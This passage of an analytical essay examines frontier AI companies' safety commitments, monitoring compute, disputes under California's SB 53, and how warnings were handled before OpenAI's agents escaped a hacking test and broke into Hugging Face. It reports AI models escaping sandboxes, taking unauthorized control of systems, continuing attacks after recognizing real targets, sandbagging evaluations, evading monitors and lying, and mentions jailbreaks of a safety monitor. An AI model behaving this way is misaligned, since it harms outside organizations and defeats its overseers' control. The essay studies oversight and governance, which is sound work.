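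OpenAI had also changed the kind of safety work it wanted. When Leike left, Altman and Brockman wrote that the company needed "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing" and attention to the models it was developing, with less emphasis on theoretical approaches to future ones. Moving the team's researchers into the wider research organization fits this view. Holmes considered the case for the move in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but thought critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. Safety researchers who work beside the people building a model may well have more influence on it. But once they are spread across the company, they no longer have their own budget, and it is much harder to tell how much compute their work receives.

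### The 20% for monitoring

OpenAI gave another 20% figure in August 2026, when it slowed some of its training to strengthen safeguards. It had expanded the automated monitoring of its models, and it estimated that this used roughly 20% as much compute as the activity being monitored. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which look for unauthorized access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that the company would not bill customers for the extra cost.

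This percentage applies to only part of OpenAI's compute, so it is a different quantity from the one the company promised in 2023. When OpenAI announced the system, it required monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and for evaluations, if these involved tools and a model at least as capable as one called Sol. For the more powerful Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute in a month, including 30 to run monitored models. The monitoring adds 6 units, which is 5.7% of the new total of 106, and none of them has to go to research on controlling future systems.

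The two percentages should also be judged in opposite ways when they fall. If engineers find a way to monitor equally well with half the compute, the overhead drops to 10% and the company is no less safe. If a company halves its compute for alignment research, less research gets done, unless the researchers have found a way to do it with less compute. Still, monitoring would count towards the pledge under Altman's 2024 wording, since it is plainly a safety effort. Under the 2023 wording, OpenAI would have to argue that monitoring today's models is part of solving superintelligence alignment. That argument has some basis, because the company's research aims included using AI to supervise AI, but routine monitoring is a safeguard the company would need anyway.

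OpenAI had paused many research jobs until it could move them into more secure computing environments, and it wrote in its August statement that it was moving safety and alignment work first. If it did so, safety researchers resumed work before others, the reverse of what the Superalignment team had experienced. OpenAI has not published how long each group waited.

Published accounts of spending at other developers do not show how much goes to safety research either. Epoch AI has divided the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, into compute for research and development, other compute, staff and everything else, though it did not separate out Anthropic's staff costs. Research and development would include both an experiment on detecting deception and one on writing better code. Counting published safety papers would not show how much compute safety research uses,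 since an important paper can need very little, as the Superalignment team's own output suggests.

### A pledge that outsiders could check

A developer that wanted others to be able to check such a promise could write something like this:

In every quarter of 2027 and 2028, at least 10% of all the computing operations we perform, on our own chips or rented ones, will go to research on controlling models more capable than today's. Monitoring, misuse filters and tests required for a release do not count toward the 10%. An outside auditor will calculate the percentage from our job records and publish it within 60 days of the quarter's end.

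The 10% is arbitrary, and a smaller number would be just as easy to check. The denominator matters more. The text defines it as all the compute the company runs, so growth cannot shrink the promise as it does under Readings A and B. A company could instead promise a share of its present stock, if it states the size of that stock and whether it includes chips on order. The quarterly period prevents the company from leaving nearly all of the compute to the final year. Letting a new team carry unused compute forward might be reasonable, but the company should then publish the amount carried and the deadline for delivering it.

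The numerator needs a unit as well as a definition of the work. Suppose a safety team gets 10% of a company's GPU hours, but on older chips that run a third as fast as everyone else's. Its share of the actual computing is about 3.6%. Counting operations instead of hours corrects for the difference in speed, but it is still a rough measure because older chips may also have too little memory for the largest models. The company should also count the compute the team used, and report separately what it offered and what it refused, because a team that left half its allocation idle can end the quarter with the same percentage as a team whose requests the company refused.

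Deciding what counts as safety work is the hardest part, because much research makes a model both safer and easier to sell. Training a model to follow instructions, for instance, helps prevent harmful behaviour and also improves the product. Altman told The New Yorker, as quoted by Tech Brew, that OpenAI would run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", but "safety-adjacent" could cover almost any project. One possible test is whether the company would have run the job anyway for commercial reasons. Staff can disagree about that too, so the company would do better to publish a list of eligible kinds of project before the quarter begins, with a rule for dividing the mixed ones.

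Whoever allocates the compute should not also report the percentage. At OpenAI, the executives who refused the team's requests were also responsible for research and technology that needed the same chips, and nobody else published a figure. An auditor would need to inspect the compute logs, but the public would need only the percentage, which reveals little to competitors about the size of the company's operations.

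A compute quota may tempt a team to run wasteful jobs at the end of a quarter to reach the number, and it does not measure the quality of the research. It would also stop managers from moving compute to a more urgent safety problem, such as a flaw in a model already in use, if that work did not count toward the quota. For these reasons, a developer might reasonably decline to promise a fixed share. A developer that does promise one could make it legally binding by including the promise in its SB 53 framework.

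## Deciding whether a safety rule applies to a model

Most commitments in a safety policy apply only if a model meets some condition, unlike a pledge of compute, which applies from the day a company makes it. People inside the company decide whether the policy covers the model at all, whether the model has reached a threshold, and which safeguards must follow. If they resolve every doubt in favour of release, they can launch a dangerous model without breaking the policy as written.

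### Who decides, and on what wording

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group takes part in all of these decisions. The Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated release with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks the company has not already addressed. OpenAI's examples include every frontier model it plans to release, a significant change in how it offers an existing model, and a small update with "unexpectedly significant" gains in capability. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group decides. The wording on small updates is partly circular, because staff would have to test an update to learn whether it has improved enough to need testing.

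The group also judges whether a covered model has crossed a threshold. Test scores alone do not settle this, and the people judging know the consequences of a positive finding. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure.

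The choice of safeguards leaves even more room for judgment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, called OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" standard for High models "super vague" because the same words would suit any level of danger. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reported that testers had found six universal jailbreaks, prompts that reliably defeat a safeguard across many harmful requests, for the monitor meant to block cyberattack requests. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI still judged the risk sufficiently minimized, partly because it would also watch users' accounts and fix any jailbreaks that were discovered. The standard would also have allowed another company to refuse to release the model on the same evidence.

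OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It can do so only if it announces the change, the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and its own safeguards remain stricter than the competitor's.

Discretion can also make a company more careful. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High threshold in cybersecurity, but treated the model as High because it could not rule that out. A rule that relied only on fixed scores might have missed a danger that the tests did not measure. Still, the phrase "sufficiently minimize" does not let outsiders predict what the company will do.

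### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) measured how much twelve companies had committed to in writing. It scored each company on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and included the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

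They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. Suppose two companies are scored on two criteria of equal weight, appointing a risk officer and setting conditions for a pause. One company scores 60% on the officer and nothing on the pause, and the other does the reverse. Each scores 30% overall, but the peer ceiling is 60%. For the twelve real companies, the peer ceiling was 54%, three times the median score.

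| Part of the framework | Peer ceiling | Median | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% | 22 |

Stelling and colleagues suggest that the governance gap is so wide because companies can copy audits and risk officers from older industries, while some methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. Copying competitors would help least with risk analysis and evaluation, the part that includes thresholds, because the ceiling is lowest there. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. For major steps such as pausing development, most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate".

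The study checks whether companies' written policies contain a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether companies act on it, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company takes 18% of the necessary precautions. The benchmark also comes from industries with decades of practice. But Stelling and colleagues also found that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them, which does not depend on the exact scores. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) reached an even stronger conclusion about one company, stated in their title: *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*.

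Critics can show that a company broke a promise only if the promise was definite. In the four disputes that follow, critics thought the company had made a definite promise.

### Google's Deep Think and the meaning of an update

Google's Frontier Safety Framework, as quoted by Gallagher, commits the company to evaluating a model update that brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.

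The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations for the updated Deep Think. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and had concluded that the launch was safe. The following week Google brought out a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and published a separate model card for it. The Midas Project inferred that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model. If so, users had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of the previous one.

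Google can fairly reply that the quoted clause requires it to run evaluations, not to publish them, and that it ran extra ones. The comparison of scores exaggerates the change because Deep Think uses more computation on each problem than Gemini 3 Pro does in its ordinary mode, so the previous version of Deep Think would be a better baseline. The scores also measure skill at solving abstract puzzles, which is different from the ability to help someone make a weapon.

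Google's first answer is still weak because the clause depends on how much performance improved, so the company might have had to test the update even if the underlying model was the same. The second answer matters more, because Google kept the commitment as quoted if the additional evaluations covered severe risks and it finished them before 12 February, and breached it otherwise. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, so the account of Google's replies comes from its accuser, and it does not establish what the tests covered. Whether Google broke the commitment therefore remains disputed on this evidence.

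Which model the updated Deep Think ran on also matters under SB 53. If it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google arguably had to publish the risk summary for a new frontier model a week before it published the model card.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule that left much less to judgment. According to Gallagher, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when a prompt gives it a reason to lie. One week after publishing the policy, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%.

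xAI's answer was that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. The Information reported the release as a violation, based on the company's own documents, after the watchdog AI Lab Watch pointed it out. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, accused xAI of breaking the policy and "trying to do so quietly". The Midas Project argued that the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater with models that act on their own, as coding tools often do.

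The rule as Gallagher describes it has no exception for coding models, and xAI could have written one into the policy a week earlier, when it was probably already preparing the release. A company might sensibly apply such a limit only to chat assistants, since programmers seldom put a coding tool in the situations that MASK tests. But a coding model can also deceive its user, for example by reporting that a program passed tests the model never ran. This case is the clearest breach of the four, though it did not violate SB 53, which took effect four months later.

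xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a figure of 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate" but also places it "just below the threshold". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because xAI's limit is on lying. If 49% is the share of lies, the model passed by one point. If it is the share of honest answers, the share of lies could be as high as 51%, or lower if the benchmark counts evasive answers separately. The comparison with the threshold makes a rate of lying more likely, so the figure is not good evidence of a second breach.

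Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. xAI's limit on how often a model may lie on a test shows why the tie to risk matters. The number made the violation easy to see, but a model that lies 49% of the time is hardly safer than one that lies 51%. The number also didn't prevent an argument about which models the rule covered.

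### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, was about what the company had to do after classifying the model. This coding model was the first to reach the preset scores on all three of OpenAI's main hacking evaluations, and the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. At that level, the Preparedness Framework requires security controls, protection against misuse and, for "large-scale internal deployment", safeguards "against misalignment". These last safeguards protect OpenAI if the model pursues aims that the company did not intend.

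According to the same row of the framework, a model that could bypass OpenAI's monitoring and also had long-range autonomy might compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough for a serious cyberattack.

OpenAI announced in the system card that it was activating the safeguards for High cybersecurity capability, but for its own staff's use of the model it relied on monitoring that did not run in real time. It acknowledged that such monitoring could not prevent harm in the way a formal safeguards report for internal deployment would require. The monitoring covered all internal use of Codex on standard setups, which suggests that the internal deployment was large-scale.

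OpenAI called its framework ambiguous in a note in the card. The company said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model with both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, and that it would make this clearer in a future version. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said that proxy tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

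The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked this autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

The critics' reading fits the text better, because the list of required safeguards does not mention autonomy, which appears only in the explanation of the risk. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* had said that the company's thresholds "map to specific operational commitments". The April 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also interpreted High cybersecurity capability as triggering misalignment safeguards for large internal deployments, long before anyone had a stake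 in this model. But it qualified this interpretation with "probably", so the wording was not perfectly clear even then.

Elsewhere in the framework, in the entry on long-range autonomy, OpenAI calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. Taken literally, this would require a report for GPT-5.3-Codex even if it lacked long-range autonomy. But OpenAI lists the report as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy, so it can argue that the entry concerns only models with that ability.

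OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the rule, because a model that can hack but cannot pursue a plan for long is less able to sabotage the company. OpenAI also applied a similar reading when it was to its disadvantage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cites the model's cyber capabilities and its ability to act autonomously as the reasons the framework required safeguards even for internal use. OpenAI paused workloads that did not comply. The critics also rely heavily on monitoring weaknesses that OpenAI itself had disclosed.

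OpenAI's handling of uncertainty is harder to defend. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but it treated long-range autonomy as absent despite having no robust test for it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested the model for OpenAI, saw it produce new findings after tens of hours of work. That makes OpenAI's assumption about autonomy less reliable, although finding software bugs for that long is not the same as carrying out an undirected attack.

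OpenAI thus assumed the model was dangerous on hacking until shown otherwise, but made the opposite assumption on autonomy. Assuming danger on hacking triggered protections against misuse that the company had ready. On OpenAI's reading of the framework, assuming danger on autonomy would have triggered protections it did not have. This is consistent with a theory-in-use in which staff are cautious as long as caution does not delay the launch, although one release is not enough evidence to establish this.

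The case is a dispute over interpretation, because OpenAI's reading is strained but possible. If a court adopted the critics' reading, OpenAI's own description of its monitoring would nearly prove a breach. OpenAI had not yet published its separate Frontier Governance Framework, so it could not cite that document as the binding one. Stelling and colleagues had noted in December that it was legally unclear what counts as a violation under SB 53.

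### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not followed the Frontier Governance Framework, its designated framework under SB 53. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the company released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without assigning any of them a risk tier. OpenAI instead assessed them under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity. By 29 September it had updated Astra's system card several times and added appendices on other products, but the card's change log mentions no tiers.

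OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance and again called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, answered that SB 53 lets companies choose their own rules but requires them to follow them.

OpenAI wrote in its framework that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that it publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports. This is looser than the commitment Nolan and Forlini describe, which is to assign each new model a tier in each of four categories. OpenAI did not promise to publish the tiers, and it could not have assigned one for harmful manipulation, which has no tiers.

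In cybersecurity, as in biology, the description of Tier 3 nearly matches that of Critical, so anyone who knows Astra's rating can infer its tier without the label. This doesn't work for loss of control. The Preparedness Framework tracks a model's ability to improve AI systems, but it has no rating for how well a model can escape human oversight.

Astra shows why such a rating would be useful. A Tier 1 model deceives people only in "narrow, highly prompted scenarios", while a Tier 2 model can "reliably evade detection" across many kinds of test, including monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI's Astra card reports that the model went undetected when it deliberately underperformed on evaluations, and sometimes evaded the company's monitors during sabotage tasks. Most of these findings came from tests in which OpenAI had instructed the model to evade detection. That evidence falls between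 the two descriptions, and readers cannot tell which tier OpenAI would choose.

OpenAI could say that the evidence is more useful to readers than a number. The card's long section on alignment includes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as an earlier model. OpenAI had also described most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, so it could argue that assigning one was not yet feasible.

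But OpenAI also wrote, without the qualifier "where practicable", that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. If staff reviewed the tiers privately, OpenAI may have kept its word, and the argument is about how much it had to publish. If they never reviewed the tiers for loss of control, OpenAI would have breached its policy. The system cards do not show which happened, so for now this is also a disputed reading.

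Beyond the question of tiers, a court might have to decide whether Astra's alignment section adequately summarizes loss-of-control risk under SB 53. OpenAI would also find it harder in this case to argue that critics are holding it to a voluntary policy, because it chose this framework itself to comply with the law.

### California's response

In February 2026 a representative of California's Attorney General told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex. On 29 September Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) linked the subpoena to incidents involving OpenAI's models, including the Hugging Face incident, which the department had been formally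 investigating since August. The department added that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law, but its summary of the investigation does not mention the Codex dispute or the risk tiers.

The subpoena is therefore weak evidence that California agrees with the critics on either point. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the hack that prompted the investigation. If the state pursued the missing tiers and a court counted each of the three releases as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

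California can also affect future disputes by deciding how much detail it expects in company frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists this among the choices the state faces as it puts SB 53 into practice. The state could ask developers to state each required safeguard with every condition that triggers it. OpenAI would then have had to say before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex whether long-range autonomy was one of those conditions. More detail would have made less difference for xAI, which had a clear limit and released its model anyway.

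## What happens to internal warnings during testing

Staff who test a model produce scores to compare with a threshold, but they also notice things that nobody planned to measure, such as an experiment running without supervision or a model using a connection it should not have. Safety policies rarely specify a response to these observations. What happens next depends on whom the staff tell, whether that person can stop the work, and what would be lost by stopping. At OpenAI, several such warnings preceded a July 2026 incident in which its models broke into another company's systems.

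### The route on paper

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, dated 12 January 2026, distinguishes misconduct from "AI safety concerns", such as noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework and weaknesses in monitoring (OpenAI, 2026). Employees should normally raise safety concerns with colleagues and managers in the course of their work. If that fails, they can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, an anonymous channel that OpenAI opened in April 2024. The company prohibits retaliation and lets staff report to public authorities without telling it first.

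OpenAI handles reports of misconduct and safety concerns differently. It aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and give an update within 30 days. An investigator collects documents and interviews the people involved. OpenAI sets no such deadlines for a safety concern and does not consider the review a formal investigation. Compliance staff consult experts to determine whether "the right decision makers" are making the decision with enough information. They can pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or a committee of the board, or conclude that it is about a business decision that the appropriate people have already made.

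This review mainly covers who made the decision and what they knew, and much less whether the decision was good. OpenAI has a reason to limit it this way, because safety staff often disagree in good faith and a company cannot reopen every decision that someone dislikes. But suppose a tester complains that an experiment lacks monitoring, and the executive in charge has already answered that the launch cannot wait. Compliance could find that the executive had the authority and knew the facts, and close the case while fully following the policy. The experiment could continue during the review.

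OpenAI treats an intentional violation of a safety policy as misconduct, so the tester could get a formal investigation by reporting one. But the tester would have to accuse a colleague of breaking the policy on purpose, and defensive routines exist to prevent that kind of conversation.

### The emails about monitoring

Months before the July incident, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives because they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time.

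The two employees said the company added no security measures in response, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the Times article. They also said that staff had spent months raising concerns about testing, and that the company either ignored these concerns or acted too slowly.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes any safety report or concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He said the company was improving its security as its models became more capable, recognized that it needed to move faster, and had slowed some AI development to make changes. His reply, as 凤凰网 reports it, does not address the emails or the executives' answer to them.

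The executives' answer is unusually direct evidence of a theory-in-use because they gave the release date as their reason for turning down the safety request. Outsiders normally have to infer such reasons. Reporters saw the messages, so the story does not rest only on the employees' memories. However, neither account dates the emails or identifies the tests. The executives may also have thought the existing monitoring was good enough, although their reply was about the schedule and did not address monitoring.

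Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions. If so, an executive with a large stake in the company's launches was also deciding how long security work could delay them.

Other staff had warned earlier that OpenAI's technology could be stolen. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said that these warnings began before ChatGPT's launch in 2022 and reached both top leaders and the board. Some employees came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann responded that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme "doing its job".

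### From a sighting in May to the break-in in July

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August, with enough detail to reconstruct most of the company's decisions. In late May, an internal team saw an AI agent (a model that carries out a task by itself) taking part in an unauthorized message board that agents had improvised. The team also saw agents reach the internet when they were not supposed to. OpenAI does not say whom the team told, or whether anyone proposed stopping the work.

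On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity on OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and found that the agents were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. The staff may have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack computers, but these agents were probing OpenAI's own network.

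The activity continued for another week, until it overloaded an internal software service late on 4 July. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline that day, and OpenAI rebuilt it and fixed some of its weaknesses. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at that time and did not see why the agents' communication mattered. Yet one team had seen activity on the board in May, and the on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier.

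By 8 July agents were on the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to their test. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the platform the next day as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July prompted an investigation, which on 20 July linked the attack to OpenAI's own agents. The company told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

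The 17 July inquiry is evidence against a cover-up, because the people who sent it apparently did not suspect their own tests. It also suggests that news of what colleagues had seen in May and June had still not spread far.

Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in. The agents later got out through a different flaw that nobody knew about, so OpenAI could have stopped the test, fixed the first flaw and still been vulnerable. Acting on the May sighting might have achieved more. According to OpenAI, the agents that set up a new message board in July had been trained while the first board was in use, and a pause in May could have kept them from learning to use it.

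Better monitoring would probably have helped too. In a companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its current system, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In the spring, OpenAI was already running such monitors on many of its largest training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the incident.

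OpenAI had turned off some safeguards because a filter that blocks hacking would have hidden how well the models could hack. That does not explain the missing monitors, since a monitor can watch a model without changing its score. OpenAI's own account therefore supports the substance of the two employees' complaint, but it does not establish that the employees had warned about these tests.

### The record of the decisions

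In its technical report, OpenAI writes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the companion post, published the same day, it writes that they "should have". *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, objects to the weaker verb. Only "should have" concedes a mistake, because an earlier response could have been possible even if every decision was reasonable at the time. OpenAI made that concession in the post, where it also wrote that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs had contributed to the incident. But it left the concession out of the longer, more formal report, which it published days after Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company.

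Sabin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several signs. The leaders of the July response missed the message board, while the on-call staff in June knew about it and let the test continue.

The technical report has far more detail on the agents than on the staff. It ends with a table of key events, many timed to the minute. The table includes the security incident of 5 July and the alert of 19 July but omits the May sighting and the alert of 27 June, which appear only in the text. OpenAI does not say who received the June advice, what the on-call staff thought was happening, or who approved the restart on 7 July.

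The outside investigation did not fill this gap either. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers what the models did between 26 June and 13 July. Two of the investigators came from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and they spent a total of six days at OpenAI. The May sighting fell outside that period, and the investigators were studying the models, so the public depends mostly on OpenAI for what its staff knew and decided. OpenAI wrote in August that it was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its response.

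### Anthropic's open connection

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems, belonging to three organizations in all. The earliest incidents dated from April. In each incident, Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that helps run its tests.

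Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. The next day, it identified all three incidents from evidence that had been in its files for about three months. It notified Irregular and the affected organizations on 27 July.

Anthropic's account mentions no employee whose warning the company rejected, but it does describe warnings in the records that nobody had acted on. In all four runs against one of the organizations, Claude eventually recognized in its written reasoning that the target was real but continued the attack. Anthropic acknowledged that live monitoring of the tests or a more thorough review of the records could have revealed the problem sooner. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* states that Anthropic had relied largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment.

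Anthropic presents its review as proactive, in contrast to OpenAI's case. It could have said nothing, since none of the affected organizations had complained and the two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. But it began looking only after it had learned what to look for from a competitor's public failure.

Google and Meta have also disclosed that their models got out of test environments and attacked other systems without the companies' knowledge, 凤凰网 reports. The same kind of failure at four companies suggests that they all assumed a test environment described as sealed really was sealed. It is weaker evidence about whether schedules contributed, because all four were also competing to release models.

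### Schedule or error

OpenAI may have followed a theory-in-use that puts the schedule first. Under such a rule, staff treat a warning as unproven if acting on it would delay a release. The executives' reply to the two employees fits this rule closely, and so does the decision to resume testing two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service. Former OpenAI researcher Will DePue thinks the whole industry works this way. AsiaOne quotes him as writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

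The timing of the first shutdown is also consistent with OpenAI acting faster once the agents were holding up its own work. A security alert on 27 June did not stop the test, but an outage a week later led OpenAI to take the affected service offline within a day. However, the responders in July also had much stronger evidence, including an administrator account that nobody had authorized, and they might have acted just as quickly without the outage.

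The other explanation is that staff made an ordinary mistake under uncertainty. The on-call staff had to interpret a hacking alert during a hacking test, and they may not have known about the emails or any release date. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so no launch depended on its results. That argument does not apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the break-in, because OpenAI released GPT-5.6 that same month. Anthropic's case shows that a company can miss an intrusion for months without anyone overruling a warning.

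OpenAI was also slow to respond to some warnings that posed little threat to a launch. In July the security firm Hacktron reported a way into OpenAI's systems, and the company at first questioned the firm's methods. Stuckey disparaged how far the researchers had gone, then apologized, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September researchers at the security nonprofit Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that exposed users' ChatGPT conversations. Their report stalled until one of them contacted people he knew at OpenAI. These cases suggest that the company generally has difficulty receiving bad news, which schedule pressure alone would not explain. Pusateri said that OpenAI acts immediately on vulnerabilities that outside researchers report.

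The two explanations can also both be true. If executives decline to add monitoring because it would take time, the on-call staff have less information when an alert arrives and are more likely to make an honest mistake. This combination fits the published evidence best, provided the emails concerned the same tests or the same gap in monitoring.

OpenAI could answer many of these questions from its own files. The emails would show which tests the employees meant and whether the executives asked how long better monitoring would take. An executive who refused a two-day delay was protecting the schedule, unless the security team had already told them the monitoring was adequate, in which case they may have received bad advice. The on-call notes from 27 June would show why the staff let the test continue, whether anyone mentioned that results were due, and whether the staff believed they had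 the authority to stop it.

Comparing decisions across many alerts would be more informative than examining any single one. Suppose on-call staff stopped eight of ten suspicious tests when no launch was near, but only two of ten in the month before a launch. Ordinary error would explain that difference only if the alerts before launches were weaker or harder to read. If they stopped about the same share in both periods, the launch schedule would be a less likely explanation for the June decision, although it could still explain the executives' reply.

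### Who may stop a test now

OpenAI changed its procedure after the incident. According to the August documents, the most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a system that would shut down a test if nobody answers. It promised clearer rules on who can pause work, who must notify affected outsiders and who can approve a restart.

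The 30-minute rule requires on-call staff to find a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June the test continued because they saw no need to stop it. This comes close to double-loop learning, because OpenAI added detectors and also changed what staff should assume when they are unsure. The rule still leaves some discretion, since OpenAI "expects" a pause and applies the time limit only to the most severe alerts. It is unclear whether the alert of 27 June would have qualified.

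OpenAI wrote that the wider pauses after the incident came at "significant cost" and delayed its research. A short pause in a single test would disrupt far less work, and a rule that allows one early may prevent a longer one. One of AsiaOne's sources said that an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August. That move is better evidence of a change in priorities than a new procedure would be, because those engineers could have been working on products.

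The new time limit would not have helped the two employees who sent the emails, because it applies to monitoring alerts and they were warning that the monitoring itself was inadequate. Under the January policy, OpenAI would still have no deadline for answering them and no duty to pause the tests while it considered their concern. SB 53 would not entitle them to monthly updates either, because it requires those for reports made through the anonymous channel, not for emails to an executive.

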